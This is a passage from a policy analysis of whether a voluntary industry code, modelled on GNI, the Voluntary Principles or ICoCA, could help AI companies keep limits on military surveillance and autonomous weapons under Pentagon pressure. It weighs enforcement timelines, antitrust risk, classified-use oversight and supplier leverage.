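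This lack of coordination matters because somebody has to bring the parties together to write a code. The US and British governments did this for the oil companies and NGOs in 2000, and a congressional hearing and a proposed law gave the internet companies a reason to finish GNI's rules. The government that would normally put such pressure on American AI companies is also their customer.

A law would avoid several of these problems because it would bind every supplier and the agencies too. No company would lose work to a less careful rival. The Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic was that the company was imposing its own views on an elected government. Under such a law, a supplier could refuse an unlawful use without doing that.

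But Congress might not act, or might pass something weak. Laws also tend to exempt military work. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. And a law on secret programmes still relies on people with access to those programmes to report breaches.

A code could also make a law less likely, as MSI Integrity warned. The Alignment Forum framework is meant to avoid this by letting a company drop a red line if Congress passes matching binding rules with independent enforcement. The chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers must first agree that the law protects people at least as well, so a company can't use a weak law as an excuse to drop a red line. But the industry could still tell Congress that the framework makes a law unnecessary, as American oil companies did with EITI.

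### The January 2026 demand under three codes

Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all belonged to one code when the Pentagon ordered "any lawful use" clauses on 9 January 2026, and that the code had included Anthropic's two red lines, against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No existing code bans either. The shared code might have worked like GNI, the Voluntary Principles or ICoCA, the private security association.

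| Step | GNI model | Voluntary Principles model | ICoCA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon orders the clause | Each company asks for the legal basis and can seek advice from the accountability committee | Companies assess the risks and can raise shared concerns with the government | Companies cite the standard against which auditors certified them |
| Talks continue until February | Each makes its best efforts to keep the limits | Each uses its influence, and member governments may help | Each risks its certification if it drops the limits |
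| A member signs without limits | A special review of at least 120 days, then possible expulsion | At least two and a half years before expulsion | The board may suspend or expel the company |
| The model runs on a classified network | The assessor sees what secrecy law allows | The company reports on itself | Reviewers can check policies but not classified use |
| Someone harmed complains | GNI forwards the complaint to the company | Only a member can raise it | Staff can review the company's procedure or offer mediation |

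All three would have helped in January. With a published code, both Anthropic and the Pentagon would have known that Anthropic's rivals had accepted the same limits. The Voluntary Principles would probably have been the most useful during the talks, because they encourage companies to approach a government together.

In February, xAI would have been in clear breach. Under GNI's rules, a special review that began on 1 March could not have ended before the end of June. Under the Voluntary Principles, a first letter in March 2026 could not have led to expulsion before September 2028. Under either set of rules, Grok would have been available for classified work long before xAI faced any sanction.

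OpenAI would have been a harder case. It said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic but accepted the term "all lawful purposes". GNI's board has found good faith in every assessment it is known to have judged, and would probably have done so here. The contract that replaced Anthropic's would then have passed under the code. To prevent this, members would have to agree on the red lines and on details such as what counts as human control and where a model may run.

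ICoCA's threat of lost sales would not have worked here, because the Pentagon would hardly have required suppliers to be certified as keeping the limits it wanted them to drop.

None of the three models would have protected Anthropic from the supply chain risk designation. The codes have sanctions for members that break the rules but no fund, insurance or duty of support for a member that a government punishes for following them.

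### If a rival takes the contract

The most obvious objection to a code is that it would only change who does the work. xAI signed before the deadline, and OpenAI signed within hours of Hegseth's announcement. A government could also run a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) without negotiating each use with anyone.

The best reply is that a code can improve the terms of a sale even when it cannot prevent the sale. OpenAI, for example, obtained tighter surveillance terms in March and kept control of its safeguards. A code could start with conditions the Pentagon has already accepted from one supplier and ask the others to insist on them too. A rival that accepted weaker terms would have to explain why it offered less protection than OpenAI.

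This would produce a modest code, well short of what Anthropic wanted on weapons, but it would make the Pentagon less able to play suppliers off against each other over the basic protections. If the weaker suppliers stayed out, the code's effect would depend on whether the Pentagon thought their models were good enough, which could change with each new release.

### Competition law

A joint refusal could also be illegal. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was an unlawful boycott, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its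 ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. If four AI companies privately agreed to turn down a Pentagon contract clause, a court might find the agreement illegal despite their good intentions.

AI companies would have a better case than the lawyers, because they would not be asking for more money. US law also lets competitors lobby the government together, and often lets them set safety standards through an open process. The legal risk grows if the companies agree to punish a member for making a sale. It would be safer for NGOs and academics to propose the limits, and for each company to decide alone whether to adopt them and announce its own decision. The 2012 campaign against Pakistan's internet filter worked much like this, with individual firms making their own commitments.

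Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but in this dispute the department belonged to the same administration as the buyer. Congress could grant an exemption from antitrust law, but a Congress willing to do that might as well write the limits into law.

### Assessors without security clearance

EFF left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) because secret orders prevented companies from telling assessors what they had done, and most military uses of AI are at least as secret. Assessors could apply for clearances, but the government decides who gets one, and vetting for Anthropic's took 18 months. GNI has few resources for this, with 13 accredited assessors and total expenses of about $1.4 million in 2024.

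The Alignment Forum framework partly addresses the problem of secrecy. Two or three of the seven reviewers would hold security clearances and give the others an unclassified summary, such as whether a system meets the standard on human control and why. If the others doubted the summary, they could ask a second person with a clearance to review the case. The yearly report would also state how many reviews secrecy had limited, so staff would at least know how much the company could not properly check.

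According to the framework, these summaries belong to the company and the government has no power to classify them. That seems optimistic, since an official could claim that "this system fails the human control test" reveals how a secret weapon works. The framework provides outside lawyers for a reviewer who faces such a claim, and suspends the duty to report if the lawyers confirm a real legal risk.

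Assessors without clearances can still check a lot before the secret work starts. They can read the unclassified contract terms, ask who approved the sale, and find out whether the company kept the ability to monitor the model and suspend the service. They could also learn that a company had refused to put a general model on a sealed network for targeting work. But they could not see what officers did with a model on a monitored network. For that, a code would have to rely on the company's cleared staff, or on inspectors general and congressional committees, who answer to the public rather than to the company.

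### A buyer that can punish suppliers

The Pentagon's greatest power over Anthropic was its ability to drive away other customers through a designation, since the contract itself was worth at most $200 million. Suppose a supplier with $20 billion a year in other sales refuses a contract of that size. The lost contract equals about 1% of those sales. If a designation then frightens away a tenth of its other business, it loses $2 billion, ten times as much. Anthropic says its own losses run to billions of dollars. Companies that refuse a contract to comply with a code therefore risk losing far more than the contract.

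The best reply is that the threat works much better against one supplier than against all of them. The Pentagon could designate Anthropic because other companies were willing to replace it. If it had designated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI together, it would have cut itself off from most of the leading American models, including those its contractors had already built into their products. But this protection lasts only while nearly all the companies stay in the code, and the first to leave gets the contract and avoids the designation. Members would also have less reason to expect the courts to overturn a designation, because the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's in September 2026.

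Banks, hospitals and European governments could give AI suppliers a reason to stay in a code by requiring membership, as the East African pipeline project does with ICoCA. If such customers provided $1 billion of the imaginary supplier's sales, it would lose more than it gained by leaving the code for a $200 million contract. But if staying put $2 billion at risk, it would still do better to leave.

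Customers abroad would also need to care how the US military uses a model that they buy for other purposes. Some European governments might, particularly if they worried about surveillance of their own citizens, whom Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits don't protect. But many of these governments rely on American military help and might not want to penalise a company for supplying the US military.

A US government requirement would be much stronger. The State Department adopted its rule for embassy guards when the government wanted its contractors to behave better. Congress could require something similar for military AI and bar the government from designating a supplier only because it followed the code.
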